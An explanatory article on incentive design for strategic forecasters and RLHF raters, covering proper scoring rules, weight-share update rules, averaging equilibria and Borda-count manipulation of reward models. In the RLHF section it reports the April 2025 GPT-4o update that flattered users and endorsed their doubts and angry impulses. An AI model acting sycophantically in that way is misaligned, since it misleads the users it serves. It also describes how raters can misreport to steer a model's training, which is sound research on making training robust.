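# Experts who seek influence on outcomes rather than a reputation for accuracy

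## Forecasters, raters and the rules that combine their reports

Election forecasts, forecasting tournaments and the training of chatbots all combine numbers from many people into a single result. Polling firms survey voters and publish each candidate's share, and an election forecaster averages their polls. In its forecast for the 2026 US midterm elections, Silver Bulletin, the site of the statistician Nate Silver, gives a poll more weight if it is recent, has a large sample and comes from a highly rated firm. According to the site's notes on polling averages, a firm's rating depends on its past accuracy and its membership of professional bodies that promote transparency. A chatbot's developer trains it on the scores that raters give its answers. A rater may want to change how the chatbot behaves, for instance to make it disagree with users more often.

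The pollster wants a high weight, whichever candidate the forecast favours, while the rater wants to change the chatbot and values weight only as a means to that. A system can therefore get honest reports from the pollster by tying weight to accuracy, but the rater may accept a lower accuracy score to get a result closer to their taste.

A weight-seeking participant reports so as to gain a high weight, whatever the result. A result-seeking participant reports so as to bring the result closer to their ideal point, the result they would choose if they alone decided. Participants can have ordinary commercial reasons to seek weight. A pollster with a low public rating can lose future business (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017, *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*). The Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting contest, gave its top 2% of forecasters perks such as paid conference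 travel, which Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) cite as motivation for *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*.

A person's occupation does not determine their aim. A campaign that publishes its own poll may care more about the headline than about how anyone rates the poll, and Silver Bulletin starts by assuming that a partisan poll of the national vote for Congress leans about 1.7 points towards its sponsor. A rater on a short contract may care only about keeping it.

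### Prediction with expert advice

Computer scientists study the pollster's situation under the name "prediction with expert advice". An expert, in this literature, is anyone whose report the system uses, and the word implies nothing about how much they know. The classical model treats experts as passive sources of numbers. Roughgarden and Schrijvers gave them a choice about what to send, so that a round runs as follows:

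1. Each expert forms a belief, the probability they privately give to an event, such as rain tomorrow or a candidate's victory.
2. Each expert sends the system a report between 0 and 1, which may differ from the belief.
3. The system takes a weighted average of the reports as its own forecast.
4. The event becomes known: 1 if it happened, 0 if it did not.
5. The system works out how far its own forecast and each report missed, and updates the experts' weights for the next round.

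The system stores a raw weight for each expert, usually starting at 1. Dividing this by the sum of all the experts' raw weights gives the expert's weight share, which determines their influence on the forecast. Freeman and colleagues point out that doubling every raw weight would change nobody's influence. Some versions of the model skip the averaging in step 3 and follow one expert chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the weight shares.

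The usual measure of such a system is regret, which is how much worse it did over all rounds than the single best expert would have done. Suppose a system has two experts, A and B, and in each round multiplies each expert's raw weight by 1 minus half that expert's loss, where the loss is the squared distance between the expert's report and the outcome.

| Round | A's report | B's report | A's weight share | System's forecast | Event | A's loss | B's loss | System's loss |
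|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.544 | 0.437 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.582 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.426 |

After the first round A's raw weight is 0.98 and B's is 0.82, so A's share rises from one half to 0.98/1.80, or about 0.544. Over the three rounds A is the better expert, with a total loss of 0.29. The system lost 0.426, so its regret is 0.426 − 0.29 = 0.136. Regret compares the system with the best single expert over the whole run, so it does not include any extra penalty for failing to switch to B in the last round, when B did better than A.

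A plain average of the two reports would have lost 0.425 here, slightly less than the weighted one. Three rounds are too few for reweighting to help, and the guarantees concern long runs. Freeman and colleagues note that with T rounds and K experts, standard methods keep regret within a constant multiple of √(T ln K). A hundred times as many rounds raises the bound on total regret only tenfold, so the bound on regret per round falls to a tenth. Researchers say that a system has "no regret" when its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

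Once experts can misreport, a system's regret can be measured against either their reports or their beliefs. Suppose A believed 0.9 in the third round but reported 0.6. A's reports still lose 0.29 in total, but A's beliefs would have lost only 0.14. The system's regret against those beliefs is 0.286, about double its regret against the reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use beliefs as the benchmark, since a system that matches the best of a set of distorted reports may still have failed to use most of what its experts knew.

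### Scores that make honesty the best forecast

The squared distance in the table is the quadratic loss, (r − y)², where r is the report and y is the event. Forecasters also call it the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier. Its main attraction is that experts minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Let such an expert hold the belief b. In their own eyes the event happens with probability b, and the loss is then (r − 1)². With probability 1 − b it does not happen and the loss is r². The expected loss is

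b(r − 1)² + (1 − b)r² = r² − 2br + b = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero when r = b and positive otherwise. The second term, b(1 − b), reflects the expert's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report, so the expert minimizes the expected loss only by reporting b. An expert who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by reporting 0.9 and 0.30 by reporting 1. Small lies add little to the expected loss because the penalty grows with the square of the gap.

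A scoring rule for forecasts is proper if experts get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Many natural scores are not proper, including the absolute loss |r − y|, where r is the report and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the event has probability b expects to lose b + r(1 − 2b). This is linear in r, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. An expert who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting it and only 0.30 by reporting 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe two experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so their reports tie even though the two beliefs together clearly favour the event. They add that FiveThirtyEight, where Silver published his forecasts at the time, rated pollsters mainly by absolute error.

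The derivation relies on the expert caring only about their expected loss. It also relies on someone eventually observing the outcome y, meaning whether the event happened.

### The same cycle with raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline. The developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Raters then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a numerical score that fits those choices. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first step. A popular shortcut,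 direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The reward model pools the raters' judgements. The standard assumption is that if one answer scores d points more than another, a rater prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores therefore mean an even split, and a one-point lead means that about 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring answer. Conversely, if 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the best-fitting lead is about one point. If ten of those 73 change their minds, it drops to about half a point. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this as implicit voting because the training procedure compresses the judgements of people who disagree into one score, and so applies a voting rule whether or not its designers intended one.

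RLHF therefore fits much of the framework of expert advice. A rater's comparison is a report, fitting the reward model corresponds to taking the weighted average, and the trained chatbot is the result. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline version, where the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons, from an online version, where the developer keeps collecting new ones during training. The online version has rounds, which Hao and Duan (2024) describe in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. In each round, the current model produces pairs of answers, each rater sends a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they prefer the first, the system averages the numbers, and the developer retrains the model on the averages. The cycle repeats, perhaps every week. Hao and Duan say that current practice gives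 all raters the same weight, and they propose updating the weights after every round, as a forecasting system would.

Raters can change a chatbot's behaviour without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes in combination, but thought the clicks had probably contributed because users tend to favour agreeable answers.

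Every weather forecaster has to accept whether it rained, but often nothing comparable settles which of two chatbot answers was right. In the standard model, nobody observes the quality of an answer, and the raters' comparisons are the only evidence about it. Raters also differ in their values, so one may like blunt answers and another gentle ones without either making a forecasting error. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether training should aim at the average person's preferences, those of a particular group or each user's own.

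Hao and Duan filled the gap in 2024 by assuming that customers' later experience reveals which answer was really preferable. They are more cautious in their extended version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), which covers only prompts with a checkable answer, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., which road sensors can confirm after a delay. They say that ordinary crowdsourcing, such as on Amazon Mechanical Turk, offers no such check. The scheme therefore doesn't cover most questions of tone, helpfulness or political balance.

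### What "incentive-compatible" promises

Economists use "mechanism" for a rule, announced in advance, that fixes what reports people may send and how those reports determine the result, the weights for the next round and any payments. The forecasting system above is a mechanism, and so is an RLHF pipeline. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a developer obtains feedback through a mechanism rather than merely observing it, and that the people giving it may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. An and Du repeat a common description of mechanism design as "inverse game theory". Game theory predicts what people will do under given rules, while a mechanism designer starts from the behaviour they want and looks for rules that would produce it.

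A mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is the best choice for every participant. A forecaster reports truthfully by stating their belief, and a rater by stating the judgement they actually hold about the two answers. Which choice is best depends on what the participants want, which the designer has to assume. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an expert wants the highest expected raw weight, while Freeman and colleagues assume that the expert wants the highest expected weight share in the next round. An update rule can be incentive-compatible under one of these assumptions and fail under the other. The corresponding property for result-seeking participants is strategyproofness, which means that truthful reporting serves them best whatever the others report.

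The assumption that experts want a reputation for accuracy fails in weather forecasting. Forecasters who address the public tend to overstate small chances of rain because people dislike getting wet without warning. Roughgarden and Schrijvers cite the example of a 5% chance that is reported on air as 25%. Under the quadratic loss, that exaggeration raises the forecaster's expected loss from 0.0475 to 0.0875. The score correctly penalises the exaggeration, but a forecaster who cares more about the audience than about the score will continue to exaggerate.

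The same question applies to Hao and Duan's guarantee for raters. Their 2024 paper opens with raters who misreport to pull the system towards their own preferences, but in its model each rater maximises the sum of their weights over all rounds, on the reasoning that someone who wants influence will want weight. The theorem that truthful feedback is best therefore covers raters who seek weight, but not a rater who would give up some of next month's weight to change what the chatbot does this week.

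## Wanting a high weight

An expert who wants a high weight may care about raw weight or about their share of the total weight. Let w be an expert's raw weight after a round and W the total for all experts. Experts maximise the expected value of w in Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, and of w/W in the model of Freeman and colleagues. In both models, each expert calculates the expected value using their own belief about the event.

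Weight share is closer to influence than raw weight is, because it determines how far a report moves the combined forecast. An expert with a share of 0.4 who raises a report by 0.1 raises the forecast by 0.04. The effect of a raw weight of 0.9 depends on the other weights, since 0.9 is half the total if one rival also has 0.9 and a tenth if nine rivals do. Raw weight can also fall while influence grows. In round 1 of the three-round example above, expert A's raw weight fell from 1 to 0.98, but A's share rose because B lost more. Freeman and colleagues argue that reputation, too, is more relative than absolute. Raw weight suits a narrower case, such as a forecaster whose bonus depends on their own score but not their colleagues'.

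### Truthful for raw weight but not for weight share

The usual update multiplies an expert's raw weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the quadratic loss and η (eta), the learning rate, sets how much a single round counts. The three-round example used η = 0.5. For an expert who starts with a raw weight of 1, the expected new raw weight is

1 − η × expected loss.

An expert who wants a high raw weight does best to report honestly, because an honest report minimises the expected quadratic loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved more generally that an update is incentive-compatible for these experts exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The result holds even if experts collude to raise their combined raw weight, since one expert's report doesn't affect another's raw weight.

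An operator judged by a loss that is not proper is in a worse position. Under absolute loss, a system that must announce either 0 or 1 in each round can keep its long-run loss to about twice that of the best expert if the experts are honest. If they seek raw weight instead, the standard update leads them to report 0 or 1, and the system's loss can be four times what the best expert's beliefs would have incurred. Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduced this factor to 2 + √2, about 3.4, by updating the weights with a different proper score. They also proved that no incentive-compatible update of this type can match the factor of two that is possible with honest experts.

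Even the quadratic loss does not make honesty the best strategy for experts who seek weight share. Freeman and colleagues showed this with an example in which one expert believes the event has a probability of 0.5 and all the others report 0. The table uses a case with three experts, each with a raw weight of 1, and η = 0.5. If the event happens, each rival has a loss of 1 and drops to a raw weight of 0.5. If it does not happen, each rival keeps a raw weight of 1. The table compares the honest report with a slight exaggeration.

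| Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share | Expected raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4667 | 0.3043 | 0.3855 | 0.8750 |
| 0.55 | 0.4733 | 0.2979 | 0.3856 | 0.8738 |

The exaggeration lowers the expert's expected raw weight but raises their expected share of the total. If the event happens, the rivals have little raw weight left, so an extra unit of raw weight adds more to the expert's share than it would otherwise. The expert therefore overstates the event's probability. The best report here is about 0.533, and it gains less than 0.0002 over an honest one.

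With a gain that small, the rule may not need repair. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) studied Hedge, a close relative of the standard update, which multiplies each raw weight by e^(−ηℓ). They proved that if η is below 1/4, an expert can always do better than to report more than 4η away from their belief, whatever their rivals report. With K = 10 experts, T = 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of η = √(ln K/T), that limits exaggeration to about 0.06. Their result also covers experts who care about their share in later rounds. Freeman and colleagues still want exact truthfulness because, without it, experts must study the algorithm and guess their rivals' reports before deciding what to report.

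### The repaired rule

Freeman and colleagues update the weight shares directly, without keeping raw weights at all:

new share = share × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)].

The average covers all the experts, weighted by their current shares. An expert who did better than the average gains share, and one who did worse loses it. The gains and losses cancel, so the new shares still add up to 1 without being divided by their total.

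The idea comes from wagering mechanisms, in which people stake money on their forecasts and the organiser pays the whole pot back out according to their scores. Freeman and colleagues treat weight share as the money. Experts stake only a fraction η of their share, because an expert who staked all of it could lose nearly everything in one bad round and take a long time to recover.

To see why the rule restores truthfulness, write s for an expert's share and ℓ for their loss. The weighted average includes the expert's own loss, with weight s. Separating that from the rivals' part, which is the sum A of each rival's share times their loss, gives

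new share = s − ηs(1 − s)ℓ + ηsA.

Under the repaired rule, the expert's report affects only ℓ, which is multiplied by a number fixed before the round begins. The expected new share is therefore a constant minus a fixed multiple of the expected loss, so the expert maximises it by minimising expected loss. With a proper loss, that means reporting their true belief. In the three-expert example, the expected share is 0.3611 for reporting 0.50 and 0.3608 for reporting 0.55. Under the standard update, the expert's loss appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share, so its effect on the share depends on how the rivals did.

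The same formula yields the regret bound. With K experts, the share of the best expert starts at 1/K and can never exceed 1. Each round multiplies it by 1 plus η times that expert's lead over the average. A large enough total lead would push the share above 1, which is impossible, and if the system follows an expert drawn at random according to the shares, its expected regret is exactly that total lead. Taking logarithms shows that regret over T rounds is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. Setting η = √(ln K/T) makes the two terms equal, so that

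regret ≤ 2√(T ln K).

The bound also holds when the system averages the reports, if the loss is convex, as the quadratic loss is. Experts who seek weight share do best by reporting their beliefs, so the bound limits regret against those beliefs as well as against the reports. The bound has the same order as the best guarantee available for general losses with honest experts, so ensuring truthfulness worsens the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

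### A test on football forecasts

For ten experts and 267 rounds, the bound is about 50, or 0.19 per round. Someone who reports 0.5 every time loses only 0.25 per round, so the theorem guarantees little over that many rounds. Freeman and colleagues therefore tested the rule on data from a contest in which FiveThirtyEight's readers predicted National Football League games, 267 per season. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every game, and in the following season 375 of 15,140 did.

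The researchers used only these complete records. For each panel size, they drew ten random groups of forecasters, ran every algorithm 50 times on each group, and compared the algorithm's total quadratic loss with that of the group's best member. The repaired rule had almost the same regret as the standard update in both seasons, whether the system followed one forecaster at a time or averaged them, and Hedge did better than either.

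In the experiment, the repair lost almost no accuracy compared with the standard update. The experiment gives no evidence on the repair's benefit, because every algorithm received the same reports and nobody in the contest was responding to the repaired rule. The contest also had a public leaderboard, which may have given its leading players other reasons to shade their forecasts.

### What the theorem assumes

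Each expert must hold a belief about an event, and someone must reveal the event's outcome after each round. Hao and Duan's multiplicative update for RLHF raters also requires the outcome to be revealed. Each expert's utility must depend only on their share of the weight in the next round.

Experts who look further ahead can gain by misreporting even under the repaired rule. Freeman and colleagues give a case with two experts and two rounds of reports, in which an expert who believes 0.7 ends with a higher expected share by reporting 0.699. With η = 0.5 the gain is about a millionth, so this is more a flaw in the theorem than a danger to a real system.

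*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) closed the gap with a lottery. Before each round, its algorithm goes back over every past event, picks one expert at random for each, and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability that rises with their loss on that event. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. Reporting truthfully is strictly best for an expert who cares about being selected in any future round, provided they regard the rounds as independent. However, with K experts and T rounds, the regret bound grows roughly with √(TK) instead of √(T ln K). For 100 experts, this raises the factor multiplying √T from about 2 to 10.

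Freeman and colleagues describe experts who maximise their influence on the system's predictions, as do Sadeghi and Fazel (2023) in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*. In the mathematics, this influence is an expert's share of the weight, or the equivalent probability that the system selects that expert. An expert with a share of 0.4 is equally satisfied whether the combined forecast is 0.2 or 0.9. Today's report does move today's forecast, by an amount that depends on the share the expert already has, but the utility function does not include that movement.

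### Superforecasters, pollsters and analysts

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters fit the definition of weight-seeking well, to the extent that they wanted the perks and did not care which way the forecasts came out. The theorem fits them less well, because a forecaster well below the project's top 2% gets nothing for a slightly better score.

Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a contest over a single event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not. By reporting 0 or 1 instead, she raises her chance of winning from zero to one half. The quadratic loss is proper, so reporting 0.5 minimizes Alice's expected loss, but she wants the lowest loss in the group. This happens in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college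 basketball games, on the data-science site Kaggle, admitted to skewing their predictions.

One remedy is to make the prize less sensitive to small differences in score. Frongillo and colleagues propose drawing the winner at random, with probabilities equal to the weight shares that Hedge would assign. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula requires about 196,000 events for the 442 entrants of the Kaggle contest, which had the equivalent of 2,278. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a real contest might need far fewer. Sadeghi and Fazel consider contests with several winners, which are closer to the Good Judgment Project. Their system adds random noise to each forecaster's total loss and selects the few forecasters with the lowest results. A forecaster's best report stays close to their true belief if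 the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, but not if it comes from the more familiar Gaussian.

A ranked pollster is in much the same position as Alice. Sadeghi and Fazel suggest that pollsters may publish more extreme numbers than they believe in order to climb a public ranking, though they offer this as motivation for their model, not as a finding about polls. Such a pollster is still weight-seeking, because it wants the standing rather than a particular forecast. Whether honesty is its best strategy depends on how clients use the ranking. The theorem's reasoning applies if business rises steadily with a rating that is linear in a proper loss, but not if clients simply hire the top-ranked firm.

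Employers and clients usually judge a career-minded analyst without an announced formula, by comparing what the analyst said with what happened. Some economists have argued that analysts whose livelihoods depend on accuracy must be reporting what they really expect. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this claim in a laboratory with 94 participants, half of them "reporters" and half "evaluators".

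Each round used a ball with a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. A coin toss decided which of two urns the ball came from. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the two colours were unrelated. The reporter, who did not know which urn was in use, saw the shell and reported its colour to the evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter's pay rose in proportion to that estimate, so reporters earned more by seeming well informed. The only lie they could tell was that an orange shell was blue.

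The temptation to lie depends on how common blue cores are. Suppose the evaluator trusts every report, so the reporter receives an estimate of 2/3 if the report matches the core and zero if it doesn't. When 60% of cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should think the core is blue with probability 1/3. The average estimate is then 4/9 for honesty and 2/9 for lying. When 80% of cores are blue, the probability is 4/7, and the average estimate is 0.29 for honesty and 0.38 for lying.

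Experienced reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue, and 37% of the time when 80% were. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but lying was common even where honesty could benefit the reporter. About 41% of reporters mostly lied in both conditions and 30% mostly told the truth in both, while only 15% switched as the theory predicts. An earlier version of the study, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018), also paired reporters with computers programmed to treat every report as true. Truthful plans then rose to 65% in the 60% condition but stayed at 34% in the 80% condition.

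These reporters were simply weight-seeking and had no stake in the colour of the core. They lied because an evaluator's opinion is not a proper scoring rule. A payment of 2/3 for a match and nothing for a mismatch rewards naming the likelier colour, much as absolute loss rewards rounding a probability to 0 or 1. In the 80% condition, a reporter who called an orange shell blue gave an honest best guess about the core but misreported the evidence. A reporter who could state a probability for the core and was paid by a quadratic score would not have faced this conflict.

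In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Nunnari recommends that evaluators judge experts by how accurate their statements prove to be. The computer treatment suggests that this is not enough. The trusting computers rewarded accuracy as sharply as the game allowed, but when 80% of cores were blue, about two thirds of reporters' plans were still to lie. In the same article, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain and less when the firms already have a good idea of what will happen, which fits the data better.

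## Wanting the result moved toward one's own preference

Unlike a weight-seeking expert, a result-seeking participant cares where the result ends up. When the result is a single number, the simplest utility function for such a person is

utility = −|result − ideal point|,

so that the person is happiest when the result equals their ideal point. Much of the theory needs only a weaker assumption, which economists call single-peaked preferences: utility falls as the result moves away from the ideal point on either side.

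A single number can't describe a chatbot, so *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a private reward function, which assigns a value to every answer the model might produce. A rater's utility is the average value, under this function, of the answers the trained model actually produces. The rater's ideal point is the model that would maximise this average.

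An ideal point is a preference, not a belief, so no scoring rule can test it against events. A person can hold both about the same question. A campaign manager may believe that the candidate's chance is 45% and want the published forecast to be 60%, but a scoring rule can test only the belief against the election result. A rater may want blunt answers because they believe bluntness helps students learn. A trial could test that belief, but the rater might still prefer bluntness if the trial showed that it didn't help. Some ratings express neither a belief nor a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often rate answers without holding any real opinion.

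### Averaging when everyone exaggerates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are deciding how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 (as gentle as possible) to 1 (as blunt as possible). Each reports a number, and the system takes the average. They prefer 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so honest reports give 0.5. Nobody wants 0.5, and the table shows what happens if they revise their reports one at a time.

| Step | Ana (wants 0.2) | Ben (wants 0.4) | Cleo (wants 0.9) | Result |
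|---|---|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.500 |
| Ana revises | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.433 |
| Cleo revises | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.467 |
| Ben revises | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.400 |

After the last step, nobody can gain by changing only their own report, so these reports are a Nash equilibrium. Ana wants 0.2, but the other two reports add up to 1.2, so the average is 0.4 even if she reports 0. Any higher report would move the average further from 0.2. Cleo wants 0.9, but the others' reports add up to only 0.2, so even her maximum report of 1 brings the average only to 0.4. Any lower report would reduce it. Ben wants 0.4, which requires a total of 1.2. The others' reports add up to 1, so he gets exactly the average he wants by reporting 0.2.

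In general, each participant works out which report would put the average on their ideal point. If that number is off the scale, they report the nearer end. Ana and Cleo only need to know which side of their ideal point the average will fall on. Ben needs to know the total of the others' reports.

Compared with honest reporting, the equilibrium is better for Ana and Ben and worse for Cleo. The distances between the result and the three ideal points add up to 0.8 under honest reporting and 0.7 in equilibrium, so the group gains by that measure. Giving larger distances disproportionate weight can reverse this conclusion. For example, the squared distances add up to 0.26 under honest reporting and 0.29 in equilibrium, so the group loses by that measure.

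Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that this game always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium gives the same result. With n equally weighted participants, this result is the median of their n ideal points and the n − 1 fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the five numbers are 0.2, 1/3, 0.4, 2/3 and 0.9, so the result is 0.4.

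The fixed numbers arise because most people report an extreme. In equilibrium, everyone who wants more than the result reports 1 and everyone who wants less reports 0. If k of the n participants report 1 and the rest report 0, the average is k/n. Only someone whose ideal point equals the result, as Ben's does, has a reason to report anything in between. Renault and Trannoy give an example with four people who want 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Two report 0, two report 1, and the result is 0.5. The average of their true ideal points is also 0.5, so the four false reports produce the same result as honest ones would.

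When the weights are unequal, the fixed numbers become running totals of the weight shares, added up from the person with the highest ideal point down. If Cleo had half the weight and Ana and Ben a quarter each, the two extra numbers would be 0.5 and 0.75, and the result would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Cleo therefore has a reason to want more weight, even though she doesn't value weight for its own sake.

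Renault and Trannoy's later paper, *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (2011), compares their formula with a family of voting rules that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. Under Moulin's rules, the system itself takes the median of the reports and some fixed numbers, and each expert does best by reporting truthfully. With the right fixed numbers, a designer could reach the same 0.4 from honest reports.

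Renault and Trannoy also worked out how far exaggeration can move the result in a large group. When weight is unrelated to opinion, the result is the number y for which the share of people who want more than y equals y. If the average ideal point is 0.5, the result must lie between about 0.29 and 0.71. The upper limit applies when about 71% of people want 0.71 and the rest want 0. The 71% all report 1, which brings the average to the 0.71 they want. The others already want the lowest possible value, so they cannot exaggerate in return. Under an averaging rule, people with moderate views therefore have the most room to exaggerate.

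The small examples assume that participants know each other's ideal points, which raters rarely do. However, Renault and Trannoy report from their earlier work that in a large group, the result approaches the same number whether or not participants have this information.

A French training tax is a real example of averaging. When Renault and Trannoy wrote, firms paying the tax could choose which schools or training programmes received their money, so the overall split was a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms typically gave everything to one institution, although they could have divided it. This fits the prediction that reports will be extreme, but a small firm may also have found a single payment more convenient.

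### Two raters and two answers

Raters who compare answers can't give an extreme score, but they can still exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two raters and two answers. Each answer has two features, say brevity and warmth. The balanced answer scores (1/2, 1/2) and the terse answer (3/4, 0). Rater 1 values only brevity, with values (1, 0), and Rater 2 values only warmth, with values (0, 1). A rater's reward from an answer is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature.

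The system estimates each rater's values from their comparisons, adds up the rewards and trains the model to give the answer with the higher total.

| | Balanced answer | Terse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1's reward if their values were (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total that the system sees after this misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

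If both raters are honest, the model gives the balanced answer. If Rater 1 claims to have the values (1, −1), the model gives the terse one. This raises Rater 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers Rater 2's from 1/2 to zero. Social welfare, the sum of the true rewards, falls from 1 to 3/4.

Rater 1 reports the value of brevity correctly but claims to dislike warmth, to which they are indifferent. They do this by choosing the colder of two answers when both are equally brief. A developer could not spot the lie in any single choice, since some people do dislike warm chatbots. Rater 2 can retaliate by claiming to dislike brevity. If Rater 2 reports the values (−1, 1), both answers have a total of zero, and the developer can no longer tell from the reports which is better.

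A fairer objective does not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the developer instead maximises the reward of whichever rater is worse off, and Rater 2 now values both features equally, at (1/2, 1/2). If both raters report honestly, the developer chooses the balanced answer, because it gives each rater 1/2, while the terse answer gives Rater 2 only 3/8. If Rater 1 again claims (1, −1), the balanced answer appears to give Rater 1 nothing, so the developer switches to the terse answer to protect Rater 1, even though Rater 1 was not actually worse off.

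Both examples assume the developer has enough comparisons to recover each rater's reported values exactly. The losses in both are small, but Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can cause far larger ones.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons instead of estimating each rater's values separately. The concern that raters could exploit this goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which proved that the fitted reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score.

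In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The equivalent for a chatbot's answer is its average win rate, or how often raters prefer it to another answer drawn at random. The link arises because fitting the reward model adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate matches the observed one as closely as possible, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

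Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward misreporting. Suppose five raters compare a direct, a cautious and a muddled answer. Three prefer the direct answer to the cautious one, two prefer the cautious answer to the direct one, and all five put the muddled answer last.

| Average win rate | Direct | Cautious | Muddled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
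| The two cautious raters misreport | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

To make the cautious answer win, its two supporters choose the muddled answer over the direct one whenever they compare the two. They can be honest in every other comparison. If the muddled answer were not in the pool, lying would not help them.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one response. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority a little but hurts the low-income minority a lot, so a low-income user who misreported their preferences to keep the information in could raise social welfare.

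The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The claim that raters have an incentive to misreport comes from voting theory, not from observing raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result for other ways of choosing the answers to compare, so a developer can change the ranking by changing what raters compare.

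The voting rule may also differ. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. An answer that beats every other answer head to head then wins. In the example, the direct answer does this with or without the lie, but majority rules can reward misreporting in other cases.

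*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge by proving that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, as in the two-rater example, and that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. It also assumes that truthful raters always choose the answer they prefer, and that the model picks between two answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the answers' scores. Each person then gets the same expected reward as if the system drew a rater at random for every choice and did what that rater chose. A rater can lose by choosing falsely but cannot gain, because their choice matters only when they are drawn.

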